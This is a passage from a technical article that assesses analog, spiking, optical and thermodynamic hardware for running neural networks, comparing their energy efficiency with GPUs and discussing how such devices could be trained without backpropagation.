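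Even so, conversion takes up most of the area and power in many analog designs, as Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025) note in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*. Ulmann and colleagues call this the "ADC wall". Their ideal accelerator would keep signals analog through every layer and convert only the final output, but noise from each layer would then pass into the next.

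### Why arrays can't simply get wider

Wider arrays would spread the energy used for conversion over more operations, but they lose more energy in their wires. Wright and colleagues estimate that wire losses in very large crossbars with fixed weights would probably grow as N⁴, where N is the width of the array. They note that other plausible assumptions give anything from linear growth upwards, and they left crossbars out of their main projections for this reason.

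By a simple argument, the total power lost in an array's column wires grows as the fourth power of its width, N. Each column wire collects current from N devices, so its current grows in proportion to N, as do its length and resistance. The power lost in a wire is the current squared times the resistance, so it grows as N³, and there are N columns. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the total loss by 16 but the number of multiplications by only four, so the loss per multiplication quadruples.

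Putting the two costs together gives

energy per multiply-accumulate ≈ a/N + bN²

where a is the energy of one conversion and b depends on the wires and devices. The best width is the cube root of a/2b. At that width, a converter that used half the energy would reduce the total by only 37 percent, so better converters alone give limited returns.

According to Wright and colleagues, the largest programmable arrays in practice hold about a million weights, and the largest chips, which contain many arrays, hold under 100 million. Llama 3.1 8B, which Taalas fits on one chip, would therefore need more than 80 of these chips, and a model with a trillion weights would need more than 10,000.

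### What IBM's chips achieved

IBM has built two large chips with phase-change memory. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) describes the first, also called HERMES, which includes digital circuits for the steps between layers. IBM reported 92.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test of sorting small images into ten categories. The chip also generated captions for photographs with a recurrent network, an older kind of language model. According to the review *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*, it has about 16 million phase-change devices and reached 63.1 trillion operations a second, at 9.76 trillion operations per joule. Those figures are for its faster, less precise way of reading the arrays. In the more precise mode, IBM measured 16.1 trillion operations a second and 2.48 trillion per joule, about a quarter of the speed and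 energy efficiency of the faster mode.

The other chip is for speech. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports results for two networks. A small one that spots keywords was as accurate as the same network in software. A much larger one that transcribes speech, with 45 million weights, came close to software accuracy without retraining for the hardware. It used more than 140 million devices on five chips, or about three devices per weight.

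The most efficient of the five chips performed 12.4 trillion operations per joule. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* attributes its lead to its holding the most weights. This fits the arithmetic above, since a fuller array does more work per conversion. But the speech chip has no digital processors or SRAM for the auxiliary steps, which IBM carried out elsewhere, so the figure leaves out energy that a finished product would use for them.

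University groups have built smaller chips with resistive memory. The best known is NeuRRAM, which Wan, Kubendran and colleagues described in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (2022). It has about 3 million memory devices and recognised spoken commands with 84.7 percent accuracy.

The advantage of IBM's analog chips depends on the baseline. An H100 can perform 2.9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at its peak, so the analog chips are only three to four times as efficient. The gap is much wider in decoding. At 9.76 trillion operations per joule, an array uses about 0.2 pJ per weight. The H200 in the earlier example used 188 pJ to read and apply each weight for one user, over 900 times as much. With 200 users, it used about 2 pJ per weight per user, which reduces the analog lead to tenfold. Even that is optimistic, because a language model would span dozens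 of analog chips, and sending results between them would also take energy.

### Language models that tolerate noise

Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, tested whether language models could still work despite the errors of real analog hardware. They added noise modelled on the 64-core chip to the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights.

They then retrained both models to tolerate it. The original model first generated 20 billion tokens of text. The new version learned to reproduce the original's predictions on this text while the training program added random noise to its weights and clipped the largest ones. Clipping helped more than noise. Without extreme values, the other weights can be stored as higher conductances, where errors are smaller relative to the signal. For Phi-3-mini, the retraining took about 230 hours on 96 older Nvidia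 GPUs.

The table gives scores in percent. The averages cover nine benchmarks, and the mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Version | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, maths | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original at 16 bits, no noise | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original with analog noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Retrained, with analog noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
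| Digital 4-bit weights, fixed input range | 65.7 | 69.9 | 40.2 | 27.0 |
| Digital 4-bit weights, input range set for each token | 67.6 | 74.8 | 42.4 | 37.4 |

Retraining recovers about half of the lost accuracy, making the result roughly as good as a digital model with 4-bit weights, which is impressive for such noisy hardware. An analog chip therefore has to beat digital chips with 4-bit weights on energy, since it has no advantage in accuracy. The last row is the more demanding comparison, because a GPU can adjust the range for every token, while an analog array needs a fixed range to stay efficient. Even after retraining, the smaller model lost a third of its mathematics score.

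More computation can recover some of the lost accuracy. Büchel and colleagues had the models answer each problem in a harder mathematics test many times and selected the best answer, which narrowed the gap between the noisy Llama model and the original by 3.6 percentage points. The extra attempts use up part of the energy saved.

The noise was simulated, and the experiment did not measure energy. Attention and the KV cache stayed in 16-bit digital form. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection that stacking analog memory in three dimensions could make mixture-of-experts models up to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as on GPUs, but no such chip exists.

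Work since then has extended the method to larger models and other kinds of model. In March, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reported that earlier analog studies had used language models with only 1 to 3 billion weights. By October, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) had tested Llama 3 8B with noisy multiplications in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. They train only a small adapter, as Taalas's customers can on the HC1, but their adapter also compensates for the hardware's errors.

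Another remedy is to change how the model generates text. An ordinary language model finalizes each token before starting the next, so an error caused by noise affects everything that follows. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills it in over several rounds, so it can leave uncertain words until it has more context. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, found that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise. Their evidence is stronger than simulation alone because part of it comes from measurements on a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips. The repeated rounds need more arithmetic, but analog arrays do arithmetic efficiently.

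### Attention with gain cells

Most layers of a network suit analog arrays because their weights don't change. An operator programs the weights once and then only reads them, as *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* points out. Attention is harder because the KV cache grows with every token. Writing to phase-change and resistive memories is too slow and uses too much energy for this, and it eventually wears them out.

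In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) propose gain cells instead. A gain cell stores a voltage on a tiny capacitor, and a separate transistor converts the voltage into a current, so reading the cell doesn't erase the stored voltage. The design handles each new token in four steps.

1. It writes the token's key into one column of a first array and its value into one column of a second.
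2. It sends the token's query (the list of numbers to compare with the keys) into the first array as pulses of different lengths. Each column's current shows how well one earlier token matches.
3. A small circuit turns each current into a new pulse, dropping negative results and capping large ones.
4. These pulses enter the second array, which adds up the values in proportion to the matches. A counter then measures the result.

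The signal stays analog between the two arrays, so the design avoids the usual converters. Losses in the wires limit each array to a width of 64 cells, so 16 pairs together cover the last 1,024 tokens.

Accuracy is good for such coarse hardware, which stores keys and values with only eight levels each. A version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, averaged 41.8 percent on a set of language tests after adaptation, compared with 43.0 percent for the public model. The adapted version of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, scored 51.7 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for the public version. Leroux and colleagues attribute this larger gap to shorter training, since a software model they trained scored only 50.2 percent.

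Leroux and colleagues estimate that attention would use 70,000 times less energy than on an H100 and run 100 times faster. These figures come from circuit simulations, not a manufactured chip. Each of the 12 attention units in a GPT-2 layer would use 6.1 nanojoules per token, two-thirds of it in digital control and routing, so the layer's attention would use about 73 nanojoules per token in total.

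A factor of 70,000 implies that the H100 used about 5 millijoules for the same layer. But the layer's cache is only 3.1 MB at 16 bits, and reading that much from memory should take about 0.3 millijoules. Most of the GPU's energy must have gone on something else, probably the overhead of running a very small task. The timing supports this, since the claimed speed-up implies that the GPU took about 6.5 microseconds, while the read should take less than one. Compared with the energy for the memory read alone, the gain is still about 4,000-fold, or about 1,000-fold if the GPU also stored its cache at 4 bits.

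According to the 2024 preprint by Leroux and colleagues, the GPU tests left out the rest of the network and subtracted idle power. Leaving out the rest matters a great deal for a complete model. For the H200 serving one user with 4,000 tokens of text, reading the cache took 3 percent of the energy, so perfect analog attention would save almost no energy. With 200 users, reading the cache took three-quarters of the energy.

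But every user needs separate arrays. At the density of the published layout, one user's 4,000-token cache for Llama 3.1 8B would cover about 1,000 square millimetres, more than an H100 chip. Denser cells could reduce the arrays to about 30 square millimetres, not counting the digital control circuits.

The cells also leak, and the simulated silicon version loses most of its charge in about 5 milliseconds. A model running at the HC1's 17,000 tokens a second would take 60 milliseconds to produce 1,024 tokens, so the oldest entries would fade long before the model last used them. Gain cells made from other semiconductors can hold their charge for seconds, and a practical version would probably need them.

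### How spiking chips save energy

Most spiking chips are digital. They belong to neuromorphic engineering, the field Carver Mead founded. In an ordinary network, every neuron sends a number to the next layer each time the network runs, even if the number is zero. A spiking neuron sends nothing until its inputs push it over a threshold.

Suppose a neuron's threshold is 1 and its stored total halves at every time step.

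1. A spike arrives through a connection with weight 0.6, so the total becomes 0.6.
2. Nothing arrives, and the total falls to 0.3.
3. The total falls to 0.15, then spikes arrive through connections with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The total reaches 1.15, so the neuron sends a spike and resets to zero.

A simple spike always has a value of 1, so the chip adds weights instead of multiplying. When no spike arrives, the chip doesn't fetch a weight. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* (2017) identifies this inactivity as the main source of the energy savings.

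The saving also depends on where the memory is. A CPU or GPU that simulates spiking neurons has to move each neuron's stored total to and from memory as it switches between neurons. Giving every neuron its own processor and memory would avoid this but waste digital circuits that could serve many neurons in turn. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* describes the usual compromise, in which a small core simulates a group of neurons and keeps their data in SRAM beside it. This SRAM takes up silicon area, as it does on Groq and Cerebras chips.

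Spikes save energy only if they are rare. If a fraction s of the inputs spike in each of T time steps, the chip saves energy when

s × T × (energy per spike) < energy per ordinary multiply-accumulate

Handling a spike involves routing a message and looking up a weight, which can easily use more energy than a multiplication. If each spike used five times as much energy and the network needed four time steps, the spiking chip would save energy only if fewer than 5 percent of the inputs spiked per step. Staying below that limit is harder when values must be precise, because a neuron that sends a number by counting spikes may need 15 of them to send what an ordinary chip sends in 4 bits.

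Sparse activity also saves less when requests are batched, because different users' texts activate different neurons. If each user's text needs a random 5 percent of the weights at a given moment, a hundred users' texts together need 99 percent of them. A spiking chip can therefore do well with a single stream of data but perform worse than a GPU in a data centre.

### Loihi 2, SpiNNaker 2 and NorthPole

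Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, simulates up to a million neurons. Unlike in pure spiking designs, its spikes can carry numbers, which reduces the precision problem. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips that draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel claimed more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional networks, which would be about five times the H100's figure. But its test network had 90 percent of its connections removed, and only 10 percent of its neurons were active at a time. Intel probably counted the operations that the chips skipped, in which case the chips performed only about one in a hundred of the operations counted.

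Loihi 2 can also run language models, though only small ones. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model for the chip that avoids the large matrix multiplications of a Transformer. It has 370 million weights, about a twentieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. They reported up to three times the throughput and half the energy use of Transformer models on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices, and described the results as preliminary. Halving the energy use of a low-power GPU is a modest saving, and the two chips ran different models.

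Groups in Dresden and Manchester developed SpiNNaker 2, which is more programmable. Each chip has 152 small ARM processors that simulate neurons in software, plus some circuits for ordinary neural-network arithmetic. In 2023 Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues used it to run a language model whose units send a value only when it crosses a threshold. The model was the first on a neuromorphic chip to match the accuracy of LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, but this brought the field only to the level of language models from several years earlier.

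In 2014 IBM built TrueNorth, one of the best-known spiking chips. Its NorthPole chip, presented in 2023, still keeps memory beside the arithmetic but does not use spikes. NorthPole's 256 cores contain 224 megabytes of memory in total and do ordinary low-precision arithmetic on a fixed schedule. On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, it processed about 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process.

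In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second while drawing 672 watts, and each user waited less than a millisecond per token. IBM put their energy efficiency at 72.7 times that of the GPU with the lowest latency. But their 42 tokens per joule is only slightly more than the 31 calculated earlier for an H200 running a model more than twice as large with a full batch. As with the HC1, the advantage is that the cards are fast and efficient at the same time.

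The advantage shrank when IBM moved to a larger model. In late 2025 IBM described a rack of 288 cards that draws about 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of an 8-billion-weight model. With 28 users per copy and 2.8 milliseconds per token, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens a second, or roughly one per joule. The power figure includes the servers as well as the cards, but this efficiency is still far below what a well-batched GPU could achieve.

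### Why GPUs kept the market

The objections to neuromorphic chips have changed little since IEEE Spectrum reported on the field in 2017. Bill Dally of Nvidia argued then that TrueNorth's demonstrations used an early, less accurate kind of network, and that its energy advantage disappeared after accounting for accuracy. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had run networks on TrueNorth, but found choosing and converting them "a challenge". Conventional chips had mature software and many engineers who knew how to use it.

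GPUs have also adopted some of the same ideas, such as low precision and skipping zeros. A new kind of chip has to compete with these improvements, and its users have the extra work of converting their networks to run on it.

The developers conceded much of this. Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project, said there was no compelling high-volume application where neuromorphic chips beat the alternative. Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo answered that the field needed larger chips and a better theory of what they are good at, and that steady progress encouraged him. Others, including Bruno Olshausen at Berkeley, argued that copying more of what real neurons do could eventually produce abilities that deep learning lacks. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2 partly meet Eliasmith's call for larger chips, and their language models partly answer Dally's criticism, since they match conventional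 networks of similar size.

Analog developers have a better reply to their critics, because retraining has been shown to recover much of the lost accuracy. Replacing models every year is a harder problem for them, because rewriting the weights takes time and energy and wears out the devices, as Ulmann and colleagues note. Training on the arrays would be harder still, because writing to such memories takes much more energy than reading them, as Chen, Ahsan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimation of Energy-dissipation Lower-bounds for Neuromorphic Learning-in-memory*.

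Furber predicted in 2017, with 80 percent confidence, that neuromorphic parts would be ready for mobile phones in five years. Phones now run neural networks on conventional digital accelerators instead. The most promising remaining use for spiking chips is in sensors that run constantly but seldom detect anything, such as a microphone used for keyword recognition. Their input is sparse, only one stream of data needs processing, and the network is small enough to fit on the chip.

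## Networks built from optical and other physical processes

In an analog memory array, electronic circuits still run the network one layer at a time. The most native design would eliminate those steps by sending the input into a material whose physics would transform it, with detectors reading the answer at the far end. Wright and colleagues estimate that a tube of glass could run a trillion-weight network this way with a ten-thousandth of the energy digital electronics would use. Nobody has built anything close to it. Current optical processors handle at most tens of thousands of weights at a time, and the energy figures for real hardware are no better than a GPU's.

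### How a block of glass could compute

Light travels more slowly through glass with a higher refractive index. When a beam splits into two equal halves that later meet, they reinforce each other if they arrive in step and cancel if a patch of higher-index glass has delayed one of them by half a wavelength. Smaller delays give results in between. The patch therefore acts as a weight, determining how much one input contributes to the light where the halves meet.

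The proposed device is a long tube with a trillion such patches.

1. Modulators write the input numbers onto a short laser pulse, with one number for each small part of the beam.
2. The pulse travels down the tube, where the patches delay and redirect the light so that all parts of the beam mix.
3. Detectors measure the pattern that emerges, and converters turn it into digital numbers.

With weak light, the tube would perform only one matrix multiplication, however long it was. The design gets its nonlinearity from the Kerr effect, in which very intense light slightly changes the refractive index of the glass, so the path of each part of the pulse depends on the rest of the pulse.

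Each patch is about a micrometre across, roughly the wavelength of the light inside the glass. A trillion patches fill one cubic centimetre, the volume of a tube 1 millimetre square and 1 metre long. This density is conceivable only because the weights are fixed. Wright and colleagues calculate that a patterned wafer could hold over a trillion fixed optical weights, while the largest commercial programmable light modulators have about 10 million pixels.

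### Where the 100 microjoules come from

The estimated energy for a trillion weights is about 100 microjoules (µJ) per inference (one pass through the network). The tube has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, and Wright and colleagues allow 100 picojoules for each, including conversion and modulation, for a total of only 2 µJ.

The appendix to their paper explains the difference. The Kerr effect needs an extremely bright pulse, and the calculation asks for enough intensity to shift the light wave by one full cycle over the length of the tube:

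peak power = λA / (n₂L)

λ is the wavelength, A is the tube's cross-section, L is its length, and n₂ measures how strongly the glass responds to intensity. The answer they give is 44 megawatts. A pulse with that power lasting one picosecond carries 44 µJ, which they round up to 100 µJ.

This is a very rough number. With the rounded constants printed in the paper, the formula gives 155 megawatts instead of 44. The 44 µJ includes only the energy of the light itself, and a laser that converted 30 percent of its electricity into light would use about 150 µJ to produce it.

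The tube's shape matters more, because at a fixed volume, doubling the length halves the cross-section, and the pulse then needs only a quarter of the energy. A thinner tube could still carry 10,000 inputs, and the pulse might then use less energy than the inputs and outputs. But a longer tube loses more light, and the estimate leaves out the energy amplifiers would need to replace that light. It also leaves out dispersion, which stretches a pulse as it travels and lowers its peak power.

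Heat limits the speed. Wright and colleagues cap the average optical power at 1 kilowatt, which allows one 100 µJ pulse every 100 nanoseconds, although the light would cross the tube in about 5 nanoseconds.

### Why the energy grows with the cube root

| Weights | Size of the glass tube | Optical energy per inference | Digital energy per inference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 100 µJ | 1 J | 10,000 |
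| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 mJ | 1 kJ | 1 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 mJ | 1 MJ | 100 million |

The digital baseline performs a separate 1-picojoule operation for each weight, so its energy use grows in proportion to the number of weights. In the glass, one pulse passes through all the weights, and the system uses energy only to create the pulse and read the result.

Making the tube ten times larger in every direction gives it a thousand times the volume and therefore a thousand times as many weights. Its cross-section grows a hundredfold and its length tenfold, so by the formula above the pulse needs only ten times the power. Wright and colleagues also assume ten times as many inputs and outputs, so the pulse's power and the number of inputs and outputs both grow with the cube root of the number of weights.

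The number of inputs is a design choice, but a reasonable one. The cube root of Llama 3.1 8B's 8 billion weights is 2,000, and the model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, about twice as many.

### Weak points in the comparison

Wright and colleagues call the device purely hypothetical. They describe their estimates for the surrounding electronics as "rough guesses, probably not even accurate to within an order of magnitude." They also idealise the digital baseline by assuming that GPUs run near their peak and use no energy to exchange data.

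For a single user, that assumption favours the GPUs. With the H100 coefficients used earlier, fetching one 8-bit weight takes about 94 picojoules, so a dense trillion-weight model would use nearly 100 joules per token instead of 1 joule. A large batch would bring that much closer to the baseline.

The optical advantage is smaller, however, against mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. GPT-oss 120B uses about 4 percent. At that proportion, a trillion-weight model would need only 0.04 joules in this baseline, and the optical advantage would fall from 10,000-fold to about 400-fold.

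Attention is a harder problem because glass stores nothing between pulses, so the tube can relate two tokens only if information about both arrives in the same pulse. Wright and colleagues suggest that early devices could leave attention to digital processors, but they expect this to be a severe bottleneck. The H200 in the earlier example used about 50 millijoules per token to read the KV cache of an 8-billion-weight model with 4,000 tokens of text, which is 500 times the energy budget of the entire glass tube. A design that still had to read this cache would be only about 20 times as efficient as the 1-joule baseline.

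They hope to avoid this with networks designed around the physics instead of copied from Transformers. No one knows whether such a network could match a Transformer's abilities or how to train it at this scale. They also leave a comparison with fixed digital chips for future work, although a chip like the HC1 is a closer rival than a GPU.

Another possible material is a conductor with a designed pattern of resistance, which could avoid the steep wire losses of large crossbars. But a passive network of resistors can represent only a limited class of matrices. Patterned semiconductors could do more, and small networks of dopant atoms in silicon have already performed logic and simple classification after researchers tuned them electrically. Wright and colleagues consider the physics of these devices too complicated for a rough estimate at scale.

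### Optical processors that exist

In most working optical processors, light does the multiplying and adding while electronics do everything else. The largest come from two start-ups, Lightmatter and Lightelligence, which published their designs in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips with about a million optical components. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), from Lightelligence, summarise both processors in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*.

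Two research prototypes are much smaller. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine from Microsoft, and *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Heidelberg University. The digits in the table are from MNIST, an easy test with small images of handwritten numbers.

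| Processor | Weights held at once | Task and accuracy | Trillion operations per joule | What the energy figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 65,536 | CIFAR-10, 97.8% of the digital model's accuracy | 0.82 | The processor package and its light, without the host server |
| Microsoft | 256 | Digits, 95.0% | 495 | A projected system with 100 million weights |
| Heidelberg | 27 | Digits, 98.1%; CIFAR-10, 72.0% | 0.022 | Projected total for the prototype, mostly its electronics |

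For comparison, an H100 at its peak performs 2.9 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

Lightmatter's processor has the best evidence of practical accuracy. It ran ResNet, BERT and an Atari-playing network without retraining them. Each block of numbers has its own scale, as in Nvidia's 4-bit formats. The chip also amplifies the analog results before converting them to digital, so that the converter can register small differences, and divides by the same factor afterwards. Amplification may push the largest values beyond the converter's range.

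The processor is still only about 60 percent as energy-efficient as the H100 at 16 bits. Lightmatter also acknowledges that memory and data movement would still limit overall efficiency. The company now focuses on optical links between chips.

Lightelligence's processor, PACE, multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix with an average precision of 7.61 bits. Hua, Divita and Yu (2025) report a delay of 3 nanoseconds per cycle in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*. Their main demonstration uses Ising problems, which involve finding the best combination of many linked yes-or-no choices, rather than a neural network. PACE solved these problems about 100 times faster than GPUs, but this gain in computing time is little evidence of a gain in energy efficiency.

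Microsoft's machine comes closest to using physical processes to run the whole network. Sixteen tiny LEDs each represent a number, a liquid-crystal screen dims their light according to the weights, and detectors add up the results. Analog circuits then apply the nonlinearity and send the signal back to the LEDs. The signal circulates until it stops changing, which takes about nine rounds of about 20 nanoseconds each for the recognition tasks. The machine doesn't need to convert the signal to digital form until the end, and each round pulls the signal back towards the stable answer, which counteracts noise.

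However, an ordinary digital layer first reduces each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers. That layer has 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part. A simple linear classifier without optics scores 92.5 percent on the same test. When Kalinin and colleagues used a random, untrained input layer instead, accuracy was 70.5 percent with the optical weights and 53.4 percent without them, so the optics did contribute. With the trained layer and 4,096 optical weights, which the machine handles in 16 separate runs, accuracy reached 97.7 percent.

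The figure of 495 trillion operations per joule is much less certain. It assumes a system that draws 806 watts, 660 for amplifiers and 147 for the LEDs. That total excludes the nonlinear circuits and cooling. The projection also needs LEDs that switch at 2 gigahertz, while the present ones reach 350 megahertz at best.

The machine needs about nine rounds where an ordinary network needs one pass. An ordinary network with the same number of weights scored 94.4 percent on the digits, almost as high. So even if the projection is right, the 170-fold lead over the H100 would shrink to about 19-fold for a task like this. Kalinin and colleagues argue that repeated rounds could help with reasoning, in which case the extra operations would not be wasted.

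The Heidelberg optical processor holds 27 weights at a time, but its CIFAR-10 network has about 212,000. The chip must therefore load at least 7,800 different sets of weights, which takes about eight minutes at 62 milliseconds per set. Most of the delay comes from slow control electronics that the group could replace. But any optical chip that holds only part of a model must keep fetching weights from ordinary memory, as a GPU does.

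Noise is another problem. A single multiplication has an average error of about 19 percent, and averaging four attempts reduces it to 11 percent. The accuracies in the table depend on this averaging. Without it, accuracy on the digits fell to 91 percent.

Larger optical arrays should be more efficient for the same reason as larger electronic crossbars. Meyer and colleagues expect the overhead to grow only with the number of inputs and outputs. If so, each of Lightmatter's 128-by-128 arrays should be about 28 times as efficient as Heidelberg's 9-by-3 array. The actual difference is 37-fold. If this pattern continued, an array would have to be about 4,500 wide to be ten times as efficient as the H100 at its 8-bit peak. Light loss and noise would make that very difficult.

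Newer chips are heading in this direction. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (2026) reports that the start-up Opticore has demonstrated a 256-by-256 design with up to 7-bit precision and tested its accuracy with a small Qwen language model. The company claims the design could reach 1,000 trillion operations a second. But the design streams the weights in as light, so a memory still has to supply them. *LightIN* describes a smaller programmable chip that uses 1.875 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, nearly twice as much as the H100's matrix units.

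### Computing with thermal noise

Thermodynamic computers use the noise that optical and analog processors have to suppress. Generative models need random numbers, and a circuit that fluctuates naturally can supply them using very little energy.

The start-up Extropic has published the most detailed design. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, describe a grid of cells that flip randomly between +1 and −1. A cell's neighbours set its odds:

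probability of +1 = σ(2 × (sum of weight × neighbour, plus a bias))

σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If a cell with no bias has neighbours at +1 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 0.3 and the cell will be +1 about 65 percent of the time.

After many rounds of updates, the grid settles into patterns that resemble its training data. A single large grid tends to get stuck, because it would have to pass through very unlikely patterns to get from an image of an aeroplane, say, to one of a dog. Extropic's design therefore uses a chain of up to eight grids, each removing some of the noise from an image.

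With eight grids of 70 by 70 cells and 250 rounds for each, the energy per image is

8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules ≈ 20 nanojoules

Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that this uses about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU would for images of the same quality. The GPU figure assumes the manufacturer's peak efficiency, which favours the GPU. But the images are tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing, and the group simulated the grids on a GPU. The only hardware it measured was the random-number circuit. The group's figure of 2 femtojoules per cell update includes estimates for the clock and the wiring between cells, but excludes the energy needed to load weights or move the finished image off the chip. Extropic has since produced processors, which Quanta Magazine pictures, but the 10,000-fold estimate isn't based on them.

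An even more native version would do without the step-by-step updates. *Generative Thermodynamic Computing* describes a physical system whose natural motion under thermal noise turns random starting states into structured data. The framework is so far only theoretical.

Extropic's design does not scale up easily. Adding cells improved the images only if each cell also had more connections, and larger grids needed more rounds. Jelinčič and colleagues see no good reason to expect connections that are easy to wire to suit complex data. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they added a conventional neural network to translate between images and binary cells. This network was about a tenth the size of one that would do the whole job alone, and the combined system would use roughly a tenth of the energy. The 10,000-fold gain therefore shrinks to about tenfold on a slightly harder task, because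 the conventional network uses nearly all the energy.

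## Training on native hardware and copying what it learns

Nearly all the native devices described so far run networks that GPUs trained. A hardwired chip can't change its weights, and most analog and optical devices lack something that the standard training method needs. Researchers have several ways around this. In 2026 one of them came within 1.5 percentage points of standard training on a large image test, though only in simulation. Hardware that learns for itself may also end up with weights that suit only that device. Nobody could then copy them exactly to another device, and the devices couldn't easily pool what they learn.

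### What backpropagation needs

Backpropagation, the standard training method, works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose a network has two neurons in a row, with weights 0.5 and 3 and no nonlinearity. For an input of 2, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. The right answer is 2, so the output is too high by 1.

1. The second weight multiplied a value of 1, so its gradient (how strongly it affects the error) is 1 × 1 = 1.
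2. The error passes backwards through the second weight and becomes 1 × 3 = 3.
3. The first weight multiplied an input of 2, so its gradient is 3 × 2 = 6.
4. The program subtracts a hundredth of each gradient. The weights become 0.44 and 2.99, and the output falls to 2.63.

Step 1 uses the first neuron's output, so the computer has to store every layer's outputs until the error comes back. For a 32-layer language model training on eight texts of 4,096 tokens, *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) puts this storage at about 69 GB. A block of glass stores nothing between pulses. An analog array would have to convert each layer's output to digital form, which uses the energy that such designs are meant to save.

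Step 2 needs a reverse pass. A crossbar can supply part of it, because an operator can apply voltages to the columns and read currents from the rows. Light can also travel backwards through many optical circuits. Nonlinearities are harder, because the reverse pass requires their slope at every point. Geoffrey Hinton explains in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) that backpropagation requires perfect knowledge of what happened in the forward pass. According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), most optical and electronic versions therefore calculate the nonlinearity and its slope digitally.

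Step 4 requires small, precise changes to the weights. The second weight, for example, changed by only 0.3 percent. An analog memory device that misses its target value by several percent can't reliably store such a small change, and a 4-bit weight is too coarse to represent it. Digital training systems keep a more precise copy of each weight so that small changes can add up.

One crude alternative is to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and measure the effect on the output. This requires no knowledge of the device, but a model with 8 billion weights would need 8 billion trials for a single update. At 17,000 trials a second, matching the HC1's token rate, that would take more than five days. Changing all the weights at once is faster but makes it hard to tell which change helped. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* reports a language-model test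 in which a simple version of this approach did worse than leaving most of the network at its random starting weights.

### Using a digital model of the device

The most common method is to train a simulation of the device with backpropagation on GPUs, rather than on the device itself, and then write the resulting weights into the hardware. IBM's speech network came close to software accuracy this way. For the larger Phi-3-mini, retraining with added noise kept the drop in accuracy to about 4 percentage points in simulation.

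Crossbars suit this method because they perform ordinary matrix multiplications, but other devices are much harder to simulate. Momeni and colleagues warn that the computation needed to simulate a device can grow exponentially with its size, and that training a simulation will typically be much less efficient than training an ordinary network. The method therefore saves energy only when the device is in use.

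An inaccurate simulation also leads to the wrong weights. Suppose a device's output is 2.2 times its weight, but the simulation multiplies the weight by 2. To get an output of 4.4, training in the simulation sets the weight to 2.2, and the real device outputs 4.84.

*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) introduced physics-aware training, which corrects such errors by including the real device in training.

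1. The device processes the input and outputs 4.84, which is 0.44 too high.
2. The digital model estimates the gradient as 0.44 × 2 = 0.88. The true value is 0.97.
3. The program subtracts a fifth of the estimate, so the weight falls to 2.024 and the device outputs 4.45.
4. After another round, the device outputs 4.41.

The output approaches 4.4 even though the digital model is still wrong, because the error is measured on the real device. The model only has to get the direction of each change roughly right.

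Researchers have used this method on optical, mechanical and electronic systems. Momeni and colleagues describe an optical network with 10,000 parameters; Llama 3.1 8B has about 800,000 times as many. A digital computer still computes the backward pass, and training is slow if the device's weights take a long time to change.

### Equilibrium propagation

Some physical systems settle into a state of minimum energy by themselves, the way a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Equilibrium propagation uses this behaviour to find gradients without a reverse pass.

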